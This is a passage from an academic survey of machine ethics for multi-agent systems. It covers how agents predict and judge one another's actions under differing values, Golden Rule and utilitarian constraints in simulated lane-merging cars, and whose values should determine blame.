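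Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that their model can reproduce the results of ethnographic experiments. Different value orders could therefore explain those results, but a model with adjustable weights could fit many patterns of behaviour. An agent using the method still needs a belief about how likely others are to act in certain ways, even if the method doesn't explain why they do. If the agent knows the others' values, those may be its best evidence of what they will do. For instance, a robot that knows another robot uses the father's ranking has good reason to think a gift is unlikely.

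### Judging another agent's behaviour

An agent may also need to evaluate what others have done, for example to decide whom to work with. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, present a procedure that an agent can use both to choose its own actions and to judge those of others:

1. It forms beliefs about the situation and identifies its desires.
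2. It works out which actions are possible and which are desirable.
3. It uses moral values and rules to determine which actions are moral.
4. It uses a ranked list of ethical principles to select the *rightful* actions, those that best reconcile morality, desire and what is possible.

An agent judges another by checking whether the other's action is among the moral or rightful ones. In a *blind* judgment, it uses only its own beliefs, values and principles. In a *partially informed* judgment, it replaces some of these with the other agent's, and in a *fully informed* judgment, it replaces them all.

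Cointe and colleagues illustrate this with a program about Robin Hood. Robin believes that Paul is poor and Peter is rich, and he values giving to the poor. He would like to court Marian and steal from the rich, but the highest-ranked of his principles that any action satisfies requires him to give to Paul. Little John gives to Peter instead. In a blind judgment, made without Little John's beliefs, Robin finds this unethical. When Robin judges the same gift using Little John's beliefs, that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, he finds it ethical.

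Robin and Little John agree that the poor should be helped but disagree about who is poor. Blind judgment cannot distinguish a disagreement about facts from one about values, so a judge that uses it may punish an agent for being misinformed. The judge can test whether a disagreement is about facts by substituting only the other agent's beliefs for its own. Substituting the other agent's moral rules is useful when agents have different duties, as when a patient judges a doctor by the medical code.

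The program's blind judgment is also very strict, because it counts any action as unethical unless Robin would have done the same. If Little John had just waited, harming no one, Robin would have judged that unethical too. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no degrees of rightness, and they want to measure how far an action is from being right.

The programme of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, describes agents that learn to distribute energy in a simulated smart grid using feedback from several judging agents, each with its own point of view. The learners adapted to the judges' rules, including when the rules changed over time.

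### Planning with other people's values as limits

An agent can limit what its own plan does to others instead of predicting or judging them. Nashed and colleagues give their planner a model of each member of the moral community. The model includes the states the member can be in and a *value function* that gives how good each state is for that member. An *impact function* gives the probability that a change in the agent's state will cause a particular change in the member's. The planner can then estimate each member's expected value before and after an action.

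Their Golden Rule forbids an action if it would lower any member's expected value by more than a tolerance τ. Their version of act utilitarianism requires an action whose total expected value for all members is within τ of the highest possible. Suppose an action lowers two drivers' expected value by 1 each and raises a third driver's by 3, while the only alternative changes nobody's. If τ is 0, utilitarianism requires the action and the Golden Rule forbids it.

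The experiments simulate self-driving cars merging from two lanes into one. A car with the right of way can let another car merge or continue, and without ethical constraints it always continues. The table gives the range of τ that leads to each kind of policy:

| Framework | No policy complies | Always let others merge | Depends on the situation | Always continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | never | 0 to 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 and above |
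| Golden Rule | never | never | 0 to 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, with a risk of accidents | 0 to 0.50 | never | never | 0.50 and above |
| Veil of ignorance about lanes | 0 to 1.69 | never | never | 1.69 and above |

Nashed and colleagues consider it an advantage that the Golden Rule sometimes permits no policy, because this gives developers a reason to stop and rethink. Utilitarianism always permits a policy, but that policy may be unsuitable for use.

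In another test, uniform impact functions replaced the original ones, so the planner knew what other people valued but had no useful information about how its actions affected them. The car then always continued, at every tolerance, under both utilitarianism and the Golden Rule.

In principle, every member could have a different value function, but all the cars in these experiments used the same model. The experiments therefore compare ethical frameworks without testing disagreement between agents. Nashed and colleagues suggest rescaling value functions whose scales are not comparable, which raises the same problem as adding up the parents' utilities. The other drivers do not plan in response to the car. Models that plan for everyone jointly would be more accurate, but Nashed and colleagues consider that they typically require too much computation.

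Someone must also decide who belongs to the community. In the experiments, it includes only nearby motorists, although cyclists, pedestrians and construction workers also use roads. Nashed and colleagues recommend meeting such people to learn what they value, and doubt that large online surveys are specific enough.

### Whose values decide who is to blame

Responsibility for an outcome depends on what happened and what could have happened. Whether that responsibility brings blame or praise depends on a value base, so if agents have different value bases, the same action can deserve blame under one and praise under another.

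In the earlier example, the father's robot tries to take the toy while the mother's robot tries to give it to Beth. If the father's robot had done nothing, Beth would have had a toy and property would have been safe, but equality would have failed. Under the definition that Parker and colleagues use for several values, the father's robot is responsible for a set of three things: equality holds, property does not, and Beth has no toy. This set is good on balance by the father's ranking, which puts equality first, but bad by the mother's, which puts Beth's subsistence first.

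Whether an agent has an excuse also depends on the value base. Under the mother's ranking, trying to take the toy never leads to a better history than doing nothing, so the father's robot is inexcusably responsible. It needs no excuse under the father's ranking. The parents could therefore disagree about blame even if they agreed on every fact, including who caused what.

One option is to judge each agent by its own values, since it uses these to choose its plan and may not know anyone else's. But if this were the only standard, a robot with no value against injuring people could never deserve blame for an injury, and a manufacturer could make its robots blameless by leaving values out.

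Another option is to judge blame by the values of the people affected, since they live with the results. A robot that is indifferent to privacy would miss the complaint of someone who cares a great deal about it. However, this standard can make blame unavoidable. Omar is to blame by Nora's values if he shuts the window, but if a third person in the room wants it shut, he may be to blame by that person's values for leaving it open. The standard also lets people create grounds for blame by adopting demanding values. One could limit it to values that the agent knew about or could easily have discovered, much as some definitions of responsibility require an agent to have known how to prevent the outcome.

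A common minimum, in which every agent has the same few values at the top of its value base, such as not injuring anyone, and can rank the rest in any order, avoids some of these problems. People would know in advance what they could hold any robot to, and the coordination theorem would apply to each of the shared values. However, giving these values strict priority would bring back the difficulties with small risks, and agents could still interpret the same value differently. Atkinson and Bench-Capon extend their model in *States, goals and values* (2016) to record disagreements about what counts as promoting a value.

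The choice of minimum can also favour one side. If both parents' robots had to put property first, the father's robot would leave the toy alone and the mother's would give it to Beth, which is the mother's favourite result and the father's least favourite. If both had to put equality first, the mother's robot would keep the toy because it would never gain by giving it away, and the father would get his favourite result. Although the parents accept the same values, they would still have to agree on which ones belong in the minimum.
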